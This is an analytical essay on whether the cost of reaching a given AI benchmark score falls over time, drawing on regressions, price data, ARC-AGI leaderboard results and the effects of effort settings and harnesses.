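Researchers disagree about how long reasoning will stay expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning, the training that produces reasoning models, improves results mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well. Customers then pay for the extra length every time they use the model, whereas a developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this argument but disputes that the cost will stay high. Ord's cost data came from models that were state of the art at release, so they could not show how much cheaper the same ability became afterwards.

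Epoch AI's counterexample compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach that score at high reasoning effort. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 used 5 million at low effort. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were about three times as expensive. The GPT-5.2 run cost about $70, at $14 per million output tokens.

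The token price tripled while the cost of achieving the score fell by two thirds. Tracking only token prices can therefore hide progress as well as exaggerate it.

A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold per year. This is well below the 16- to 19-fold annual fall that Roodman and Bye report for mathematics, but it fits TechSpot's description of FrontierMath costs as nearly flat until mid-2026. In the same article, Epoch AI put the overall trend very roughly at 5- to 10-fold per year. It considered its own 2025 study of token prices poor evidence on this question.

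Zhu's price per completed task did not fall, which he attributes to reasoning models raising token use faster than token prices fell. This is consistent with the FrontierMath example, because a newer model may need fewer tokens to match an old score even while the typical model on sale uses more tokens to get a higher one.

Epoch AI describes several ways in which the cost of a fixed score can fall:

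- Developers can train a small model on the reasoning of a large one, a technique called distillation, so that the small model reaches similar scores with far less computing per token.
- Engineers find ways to produce the same tokens with less computing or memory.
- Developers can train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.
- New chips provide more computing per dollar.

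Better chips account for only a small part of the fall in cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% per year since 2023. Dividing a 13-fold yearly fall in cost by 1.49 leaves an almost ninefold fall from everything else, including smaller models, shorter answers, better software and lower profit margins.

Sellers' losses could also be part of the explanation. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils H. Lehr objected that investors are subsidising AI companies, so prices may have fallen further than costs. A constant subsidy wouldn't affect the trend, but a growing one would. If sellers covered their costs in 2023 and now charge half of what it costs them to serve a request, a 13-fold yearly fall in price over three years would correspond to a fall in cost of about 10-fold per year. Even with a subsidy so large that they now charged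 only a tenth of their costs, the fall in cost would still be rapid, at about sixfold per year.

Benchmarks may also overstate how much the cost of useful work has fallen. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than larger ones and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. These models often set the lowest price for a score, so a customer who switches to one may lose abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure. Epoch AI also expects that models below some size will be too small to be strong general-purpose agents, however well developers distil them. Costs could then fall more slowly for long, varied tasks than for exam questions.

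## Regressions that hold the cost of the test fixed

The cost studies by Epoch AI and the developers of WeirdML follow the cheapest model that reaches each score. A regression can use many models at once, and it can also directly estimate how much scores rise in a year if the cost of the test stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to estimate this for GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a set of mock AIME exams. They released their study in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

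### Data and equations

Nobody had kept a full record of what these tests cost to run over time, so the researchers reconstructed one. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. Whenever a model's price changed, they added a new data point. GPQA Diamond has 138 points from 93 models, AIME has 109 points, and SWE-bench Verified has only 21.

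The researchers left out price increases, which mostly occurred when a cheap host stopped offering an old model. Leaving them out makes prices appear to fall slightly faster than they did for customers who still used those models. The researchers also ignored cached tokens on GPQA Diamond, which has few. On SWE-bench Verified, cached tokens are a large part of the bill, but the archive had no past prices for them, so the researchers used current ones.

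The main sample contains only models on the cost-accuracy frontier, so it excludes any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one. This leaves 53 points for GPQA Diamond, 42 for AIME and 13 for SWE-bench Verified. Most of the remaining models are cheap, with a median cost of 8 cents for a run of GPQA Diamond.

The researchers fitted two equations to these data:

log-odds of score = a + b × years + error

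log-odds of score = a + b × years + c × log(cost) + error

In the first equation, b is the yearly rise in frontier scores, including any rise due to higher spending. The second equation holds cost fixed, so b is the yearly rise among models of equal cost, and c measures the difference in score between cheap and expensive models of the same date.

### Half of the progress on one benchmark

On GPQA Diamond, frontier scores rose by 1.30 in log-odds per year in the regression without a cost term and by 0.68 in the one with it. A year of progress would raise a score of 50% to 79% at the first rate and to 66% at the second. At a fixed budget, it therefore takes nearly two years to match one year of overall frontier progress. The same rise of 0.68 would take a score of 90% to about 95%.

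The cost term makes much less difference on the other two benchmarks. The last three columns of the table follow from the published coefficients.

| Benchmark | Yearly rise in log-odds, cost ignored | Yearly rise in log-odds, cost fixed | Share of the rise removed | 50% becomes, cost ignored | 50% becomes, cost fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% | 79% | 66% |
| Mock AIME | 2.6 | 2.2 | 15% | 93% | 90% |
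| SWE-bench Verified | 1.1 | 0.89 | 19% | 75% | 71% |

*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises Toby Ord's argument that most of the recent gains in reasoning come from using much more computing each time a model is run. The regressions give some support to this for GPQA Diamond, where higher spending accounts for about half of the gain, but little for the other two benchmarks. One possible reason is that GPQA Diamond depends heavily on scientific knowledge, and larger, more expensive models tend to have more of it. During the same months, developers released cheap reasoning models that were good at contest mathematics.

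The size of the cost effect depends on which logarithm the researchers used. They estimate c at 0.57 for GPQA Diamond but write only "log". That is the gain from spending 2.7 times as much if they used natural logs, or ten times as much if they used base 10. Their other results suggest base 10. The coefficients and R² values of the two equations imply that a regression of cost on score would show price falling by about 0.73 log units per year. In base 10 that is a 5.4-fold fall, very close to the 5.3-fold fall they report, while in natural logs it is only about twofold.

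Spending ten times as much therefore goes with a gain of 0.57 in log-odds, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 64%. Suppose the best model one year costs $1 and scores 50%, and the best model a year later costs $10 and scores 80%. The gain is 1.39 in log-odds, of which higher spending accounts for 0.57. Adding the remaining 0.82 to the first year's score implies that a $1 model in the second year should score about 69%.

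Controlling for cost lowers the yearly rise from 1.30 to 0.68, a difference of 0.62. At 0.57 per tenfold increase in cost, that difference corresponds to a 12-fold yearly rise in the typical cost of a frontier model. The effect of controlling for cost could be smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified because costs rose more slowly there or because extra spending raised scores less.

### Does the control measure the effect of spending?

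Two different comparisons give 48% here by coincidence. Gundlach and colleagues write that the trend for record-setting models is 48% higher than the cost-adjusted trend for frontier models, comparing a rise of 1.00 per year with one of 0.68 from a different sample. The 48% in the table compares results with and without the cost term in a single sample.

In the sample of seven record-setting models, scores rise by 1.00 per year with or without the cost term, and the estimated effect of cost is slightly negative (−0.02). This is weak evidence against an effect of spending, because release date alone explains 97% of the variation in the seven scores and leaves almost nothing for cost to explain. The sample also excludes expensive models that failed to set a record, which hides part of the relation between cost and score. Still, the comparison that gives 48% in the paper is a poor measure of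 how much spending contributed.

The full set of 138 points gives a better check because it doesn't depend on the frontier filter. Adding the cost term to this regression reduces the yearly rise from 0.96 to 0.59, or by 39%. The effect on GPQA Diamond therefore appears with or without the filter, though its size differs.

Gundlach and colleagues also set price caps and plotted the best score available under each one. On GPQA Diamond, progress had levelled off and was slower at lower prices. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, scores rose at similar rates at every budget. GPQA Diamond is also the exception in the regressions, but a plateau is a stronger result than a steady rise of 0.68 per year. The regression assumes the same yearly rise at every price and averages it over 18 months, so it can't show a slowdown or a difference between cheap and expensive models. However, one good model priced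 just above a cap can make progress below it look as if it has stopped.

The relation between cost and score need not be causal. Expensive models differ from cheap ones in size, training and length of reasoning, and sellers can charge more for a model because it is good. Attributing half of the progress to higher spending requires separating these causes, though a buyer who only wants to know what a given sum bought at each date doesn't need to. If part of the price is a premium for quality, controlling for cost removes some real technical progress along with the effect of spending.

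A tester can avoid this problem by giving the same model different budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests from the UK AI Security Institute. On 12 problems from Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a small sample, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added about 12 percentage points on average. That is close to the 14 points that Gundlach and colleagues' coefficient implies for a model at 50% on GPQA Diamond. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. Spending more can clearly raise scores, but an estimate of the effect on one benchmark does not carry over to another.

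Guessing also distorts the results, because it alone scores about 25% on GPQA Diamond. A rise from 33% to 50% is a gain of 0.71 in log-odds. After correcting for guessing, the same rise is from 11% to 33%, a gain of 1.43. The correction matters little near the top, where a rise from 80% to 90% is a gain of 0.81 without it and 0.86 with it. The published coefficients therefore understate gains among weak models, many of which are also cheap. Correcting for guessing would probably increase both the yearly rise and the effect of cost, so the share due to spending could rise or fall.

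### The price of a fixed score

To estimate how fast a given score gets cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues swapped the two variables:

log(cost) = β0 + β1 × log-odds of score + β2 × years + error

When prices fall, the coefficient β2 is negative, and the price drops by a factor of 10 to the power of −β2 each year. The halving times in the table follow from these factors.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier models | 90% interval | Halving time | Yearly fall, all models |
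|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 5.0 months | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 3.4 months | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 5.4 months | 1.6-fold |

The researchers summarise these results as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. The evidence for SWE-bench Verified is very weak, because its interval includes both a yearly price rise of almost 50% and a 32-fold fall. The other intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treats every data point as independent even when several come from the same model at different prices.

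Prices fell more slowly in the sample of all models than in the frontier sample. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of models off the frontier were pursuing other goals, such as speed or skills that these benchmarks don't test. The frontier filter may also exaggerate the decline. Early models have few predecessors to beat, so mediocre ones from the first months can stay in the sample, while later models have to beat many more.

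The choice of dependent variable matters as much here as it did for WeirdML. In the score equation for GPQA Diamond, the log-odds rise by 0.68 per year at a fixed cost and by 0.57 with each tenfold increase in spending. The cost of a given score should therefore fall by 0.68/0.57 = 1.19 powers of ten per year, or about 16-fold. Regressing cost directly gives a 5.3-fold yearly fall from the same 53 points.

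Each regression assumes that all of the scatter in the data comes from the variable on the left of its equation. If both variables contribute, the best estimate is between 5-fold and 16-fold. The score at a fixed price is less sensitive to the choice of regression. Working backwards from the price regression gives a yearly rise of about 0.5 in log-odds instead of 0.68, so a score of 50% would rise to 63% in a year instead of 66%.

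Zhu's later price index shows that errors in the scores can make prices seem to fall more slowly. When he treated his capability estimates as exact, the estimated price per token fell by 0.89 a year in natural logs. When he drew capabilities at random from their estimated range of error, it fell by only 0.51 a year. Noise makes the link between capability and price look weaker, so the regression counts a gain in capability at the same price as a smaller price cut.

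Zhu also found that the link between capability and price weakened over time. When Zhu treated capabilities as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 3.5 times as much in the earliest 13-month period, but only 1.9 times as much in the last. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the link stayed the same. If the premium for better models also shrank in their data, a single yearly factor would mix that change with the general fall in prices.

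Gundlach and colleagues fitted separate price trends to bands of GPQA Diamond scores. The price of the highest band fell 31-fold a year, halving every 2.4 months, while that of the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold a year, halving every 15.7 months. The researchers suggest that developers of high-scoring models gained more from distillation and from mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The high price of a score when a model first reaches it could also explain much of the difference, as it does in Epoch AI's cost data.

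The trend fits the 40% to 60% band poorly because the price in that band dropped suddenly. The researchers suspect that competition caused this, since the price of open-weight models in the same band did not drop in the same way.

### Why the estimate is below Epoch AI's

Epoch AI's 2025 study of token prices found falls of 9 to 900 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower estimates:

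- They use the cost of a whole test run, so a model that uses more tokens appears more expensive.
- Their data begin in April 2024 and leave out any steep early price falls.
- They use almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Counting tokens matters mainly for reasoning models, which Epoch AI left out. For the non-reasoning models it covered, token prices and running costs fell at similar rates.

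The later starting date seems to point the wrong way, because Epoch AI measured faster falls once it excluded its data from before 2024.

The larger sample is a stronger reason. Each of Epoch AI's trends is based on a handful of prices, while Gundlach and colleagues' pooled regression averages over many more models and scores. For the highest band, which is closer to what Epoch AI measured, they find a 31-fold fall, not far below Epoch AI's median.

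### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the fall in price came from better ways of building and running models, which they call algorithmic progress. They started from open-weight models because competition between hosts should keep their prices near the cost of the hardware. A fall in those prices should therefore reflect technical change more than shrinking margins.

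Among frontier models with open weights, prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME, compared with 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold among all frontier models. If the difference comes from competition, then competition lowered prices by a factor of about 1.2 a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME, but the intervals overlap so much that neither factor is certain. A closed model may also have become cheaper because its developer found an efficient technique and kept it secret, and this method would count that saving as competition.

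The researchers multiplied the open-weight figures by 0.7 to remove the effect of better hardware. This leaves factors of 3.2 and 3.3, from which they estimate that algorithms make a given score about three times cheaper each year.

The multiplier comes from an Epoch AI analysis that compared inflation-adjusted prices of leading chips, including their servers. Gundlach and colleagues cite it for a 30% yearly fall in cost, but Epoch AI found a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing, a fixed amount costs 23% less, and the right correction is to divide by 1.3. That would leave about 3.5 for GPQA Diamond and 3.6 for AIME.

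Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% a year instead almost cancels this mistake. That figure is an average over all the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then grew faster as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

| Hardware correction | GPQA Diamond, yearly factor left | Mock AIME, yearly factor left |
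|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.7 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Divide by 1.30 (older Epoch AI estimate) | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Divide by 1.49 (2023–2025 average) | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Divide by 1.91 (2024 to 2025 purchases) | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The last row probably removes too much. It assumes that hosts served every request on newly bought chips, but many kept using older ones. Epoch AI also uses peak performance from specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach. Plausible corrections give an algorithmic gain of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, but the uncertainty in the regressions is larger than that range. With the original correction, the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

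The choice of sample also affects the estimate more than the hardware rate does. Across all open-weight models, including those off the frontier, the price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. That is slower than hardware alone improved, which would imply that algorithms got slightly worse. But developers were releasing more efficient models, so the result reflects variation in the prices of ordinary models more than it reflects algorithmic progress. The estimate of threefold progress therefore applies to the best open-weight models for their price.

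In an earlier post on the LessWrong forum, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated the gain at 3 to 10 times a year, using token prices and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They removed the effect of hardware more simply, by collecting prices for old and new models at roughly the same time, in mid-2025, when every host could use current chips whatever the model's age. Prices of open-weight models fell 7- to 28-fold a year depending on the score band, with a mean of about 12-fold, while regressions gave 3- to 4-fold declines for blended and output prices. The later estimate is at the bottom of the earlier range of 3 to 10.

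The post also divides the algorithmic gain between smaller models and a lower cost per parameter. The more parameters a model uses for a token, the more computing and memory traffic it takes to produce that token. For high-quality models, cost per parameter had fallen relatively little, so most of the saving seems to have come from smaller models.

Readers of the post questioned whether the lowest open-weight price reflects the cost of serving a model. The researchers agreed that many hosts choose settings that give fast answers, which raises the cost of each token, but hoped that using the cheapest host's price would reduce the problem. If hosts increasingly favoured speed, the price data would understate technical progress.

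### The rising cost of record scores

Although reaching a given score became cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year across the three benchmarks. The cost of a typical run, whatever its score, rose on GPQA Diamond and stayed almost flat on SWE-bench Verified, growing about 1.1-fold a year. Some models, however, now cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified.

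These trends are compatible because each new record can require much more computing than the last. In the researchers' example, the price of inference (the computing a model does when it answers) falls tenfold, but one more percentage point requires a hundred times as much inference, so the cost of the record rises tenfold.

The coefficients for GPQA Diamond imply a slower rise in the cost of a record score. Record scores rose by 1.00 in log-odds per year, while scores at a fixed cost rose by 0.68. If higher spending supplied the remaining 0.32, at 0.57 per tenfold increase in spending, the cost of a record rose about 3.6-fold a year, which is near the bottom of the published range. However, this calculation applies the cost effect from the frontier sample to the seven record-setting models, for which the regression showed no such effect.

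*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) looks for the same pattern in longer tasks. Ord calculated each agent's cost per hour of human work replaced, using a chart of time horizons at different budgets from METR, a research organisation. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. At their most economical settings, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer.

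The hourly costs were much higher near the limit of each agent's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, and Ord considers this moderate evidence that the cost of record performance is rising exponentially.

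Ord's evidence is weaker than that from the benchmark regressions. The chart covers few models, Ord did not plot cost against release date, and METR seems to have estimated the costs of the newer OpenAI models from those of the older o1. The hourly rates are also probably too high. To reach a given time horizon, an agent needs some successes on tasks well beyond it, so the budget has to be large enough for those longer tasks. Dividing that budget by the shorter horizon overstates the hourly cost of a typical task.

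Gundlach and colleagues expect rising record costs to slow research, because developers run models on huge numbers of tasks during reinforcement learning and testing. They also warn that access to the best models could become limited to customers with large budgets. Epoch AI argued in its reply to Ord that a high initial price soon falls, and the same argument applies here. In its example, a complex programming job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If the price falls tenfold a year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

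Whether customers with small budgets fall further behind depends on how fast the price of a fixed score falls and how fast the cost of a record score rises. Suppose a customer with a constant budget waits until they can afford the current record score, and the price of a fixed score falls 5.3-fold a year, as it did on GPQA Diamond. If the cost of records rises threefold a year, the wait gets about eight months longer each year. If it rises 18-fold, the wait gets about 21 months longer. Because record scores are high, the 31-fold annual fall in price for the top GPQA Diamond band may be a better guide. At that rate, the wait would get only four to ten months longer each year.

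## Tests run under a budget cap or at several effort settings

Gundlach and colleagues had to reconstruct costs from archived price lists. ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the ARC-AGI puzzles, reports each run's cost alongside its score, and its leaderboard plots the two against each other. It also holds a yearly contest that limits how much computing entries can use.

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the first two versions of the benchmark, typically shows three example pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that links the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, and each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two members of the public.

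ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set of tasks, which it has never published. The tasks could still have leaked, because companies' servers processed them in earlier tests. Final contest scores come from a separate private set that no outside company has handled.

### ARC-AGI-1 from $4,560 to two cents

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3-preview, an unreleased reasoning model from OpenAI, at two levels of spending. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The earlier GPT-4o had scored 5%. The table shows how cheaply later models reached similar scores.

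| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | about $12 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.2 Pro cost roughly 390 times less than o3-preview. The figure for GPT-5.2 Pro follows from that ratio. The last row is from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page.

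The o3-preview costs are uncertain because OpenAI never sold that model. The six-sample run used about 335,000 tokens per task, which ARC Prize now prices at $80 per million, the rate for the later o3-pro. From March to December 2025, it used the much higher o1-pro rate. A forum post from that period, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), therefore gives $200 per task for the same run. ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a limit of $10,000 per run, which this run met at the lower rate ($2,680) but exceeded at the higher one (about $20,000).

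ARC Prize seems not to have updated one row of its table to reflect the repricing. The row lists $167 per task for a six-sample run on 400 public puzzles, which works out to about $600 per million tokens. At $80 per million, that run would have cost $22 per task.

With the current estimate, the price of a 75% score fell 53-fold in the 11 months to November 2025, or about 76-fold a year. Roodman and Bye found almost the same rate, 75-fold a year, for scores that a model has only just reached. With the older estimate of $200, the price would have fallen about 400-fold in those 11 months.

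The price of an 87.5% score fell roughly 200,000-fold in 19 months, but this says more about the starting point than about progress. Generating 1,024 samples instead of six multiplied the cost by 170 and raised the score by only 12 points. Almost nobody would have paid that premium, whereas a customer might well have paid $26 for a puzzle worth solving. (ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.)

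In the same records, xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 48.5% at 3.1 cents per task in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.0% at about two cents by the end of July 2026. The score rose by 2.1 in log-odds in around eight months, compared with 0.68 per year on GPQA Diamond in the regression that holds cost fixed. Another model may have done better than Grok 4 Fast at that price, which would make the gain smaller.

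Little is left to measure at higher prices. In ARC Prize's *Results* table, ten releases between June and November 2026 all score exactly 98.5%.

### ARC-AGI-2 at one to two dollars

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder puzzles. Within a few months of each other, several developers released models that cost between $0.80 and $2.20 per task on it.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
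|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking (high) | 17.6% | $1.17 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 85.0% | $1.87 |

The first row comes from The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* and the fourth from *Gemini Takes the Lead*. ARC Prize (2025) confirms the costs of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in its review of the year.

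For about $2, the best score in the table rose from 37.6% to 85.0% in roughly five months, a gain of 2.2 in log-odds. For less than a dollar, it rose from 31.1% to 77.1% in three months. Both scores rose much faster than those on any benchmark at a fixed cost in the regressions by Gundlach and colleagues. The fastest of those, the mock AIME, took a year to gain 2.2 in log-odds.

In December 2025, a customer could already get more than 50% by paying more to use a harness built by the company Poetiq, in which Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly criticises and revises its own solution. According to Chollet and colleagues, the harness raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. In log-odds, the score rose by 0.6 for each tenfold increase in spending, close to the 0.57 that Gundlach and colleagues estimated across models on GPQA Diamond. By the end of July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash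 scored 61.4% for four cents per task, less than 1/700 of what Poetiq's 54% had cost eight months earlier.

### A contest with a limit on computing

ARC Prize sets the budget for its contest in advance. Entrants submit a program to the data-science platform Kaggle, which runs it without internet access, so the program cannot call a commercial model. In 2025, 1,455 teams took part. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at 20 cents per task. It used test-time training, in which the program trains its model a little further on each puzzle's examples before answering. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25%, and three other teams also passed 85%.

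It is less clear whether the two winners had the same budget. The notes to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* give the contest limit as $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or 42 cents each. NVARC's entry used about half of that, or nearly all of it if the $50 had to cover the semi-private and private sets together. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page said the 2026 hardware limits would be announced at the launch. By September 2026, the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* had replaced the $50 figure with a reference to "competition-specific compute constraints". The wording may have changed only because the 2026 contest had a second track with different needs, but it doesn't show whether the ARC-AGI-2 limit changed.

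A larger budget would probably explain only a small part of the improvement. The rise from 24.03% to 91.25% is 3.5 in log-odds. If extra computing had the same effect as in Poetiq's harness, ten times as much would add 0.6, about a sixth of the total. This is a rough bound, because Chen's program may respond differently, but the budget would have had to grow enormously to account for most of the gain.

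The contest result also reflects progress made elsewhere, because entrants can build on any open-weight model that fits within the limit. In the 2026 contest's other track, on ARC-AGI-3, the leading entries at mid-year ran Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, small models from Alibaba and Google, on the contest's own machines. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the leading team, Tufa Labs, credited better base models and the ability to read images, and found that hand-built tools made its system worse. A contestant could therefore have moved up over a year just by switching to a newer open-weight model.

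### What the effort setting does

DeepSeek V4 Flash was tested at three effort settings. Its score rose by 5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and by 15 points on ARC-AGI-2 from low to max effort.

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| High | 87.0% | 56.0% |
| Max | 89.0% | 61.4% |

Most of the difference between the two benchmarks' gains comes from the percentage scale. In log-odds, the gains are 0.43 and 0.62. The change in score from high to max effort could also be due to chance, since the semi-private set has only 120 tasks and a score near 60% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. At max effort, the model failed several public puzzles that it had solved at high effort.

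Effort has a larger effect on long tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on its Intelligence Index at several effort settings. The model scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max, and the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, scored one point higher at max than Opus 5.5 did at low effort. The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest settings grew from 10 to 20 points when Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index.

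Anyone comparing two model generations has to say which setting each score comes from. A developer that adds a new top setting can raise its record score without improving the model. An analyst who compares last year's flagship at max effort with this year's at medium may mistake a real improvement for stagnation.

A price cap solves much of this problem if the tester has run every setting. The analyst can take the best score under $2 per task from any combination of model and setting, without deciding which settings correspond across models. On the October 2026 index, GPT-6.1 Sol at max effort scored 55 for $1.27 per task, while Opus 5.5 at low effort scored 35 for $0.98, so running an expensive model at low effort was a poor way to save money. But if the tester runs only the maximum settings, the cheaper results are missing and a lower score appears to cost more than it did.

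More reasoning is often wasted on easy questions. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 reasoning tokens on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's longer-reasoning model, used 138,000. A high effort setting costs the most relative to its benefit on benchmarks where the model would have solved most tasks at a lower setting.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small video games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. To get 100%, it has to complete every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

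Because a game takes many moves, the model's score depends on what the harness retains from earlier moves. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The Standard harness passes on only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so they fit in the context window. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives September 2026 results for both harnesses.

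| Effort | Score, Standard | Total cost, Standard | Score, Adapter | Total cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

At high effort, changing the harness raised the score by 45 points and cut the cost by more than half. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. A model that keeps losing its earlier reasoning presumably has to work out the same rules repeatedly, which adds to the customer's cost.

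Higher effort made these runs cheaper, whereas it made Artificial Analysis's index more expensive to run. Astra generated more reasoning per move but needed fewer moves, which reduced the number of requests and the total tokens. In the Standard harness, max effort scored higher and cost less than the other three settings in the table, so none of those three is on the cost-accuracy frontier.

All eight runs in the table would have broken ARC Prize's old budget rule. The leaderboard's notes still give $10,000 as the maximum cost of the systems shown, but ARC Prize published these results on its ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. On this version of the benchmark, ARC Prize records spending but doesn't really limit it.

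### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The ARC-AGI-3 results from 2026 look very different depending on which harness one follows.

| Month in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard setup | Best listed score, any harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
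| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March figure is from R&D World, the May figure from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the standard scores for October and November from Faisal.

The order of the top models depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness and trails it by two points in the last column. The setup also affects how much room for improvement remains, with almost none in one column and about 19 points in the other.

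Many reports of Astra's release compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored two months earlier. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that the two scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Sol's run cost close to $20,000, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and Astra's cost about $26,000. This is still one of the largest gains at a roughly constant budget in any of these records.

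Sol already had some of this ability in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that Sol scored about three times as high when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed its history. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. Schema raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. Part of that gain came from extra attempts, because Schema replayed any game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result.

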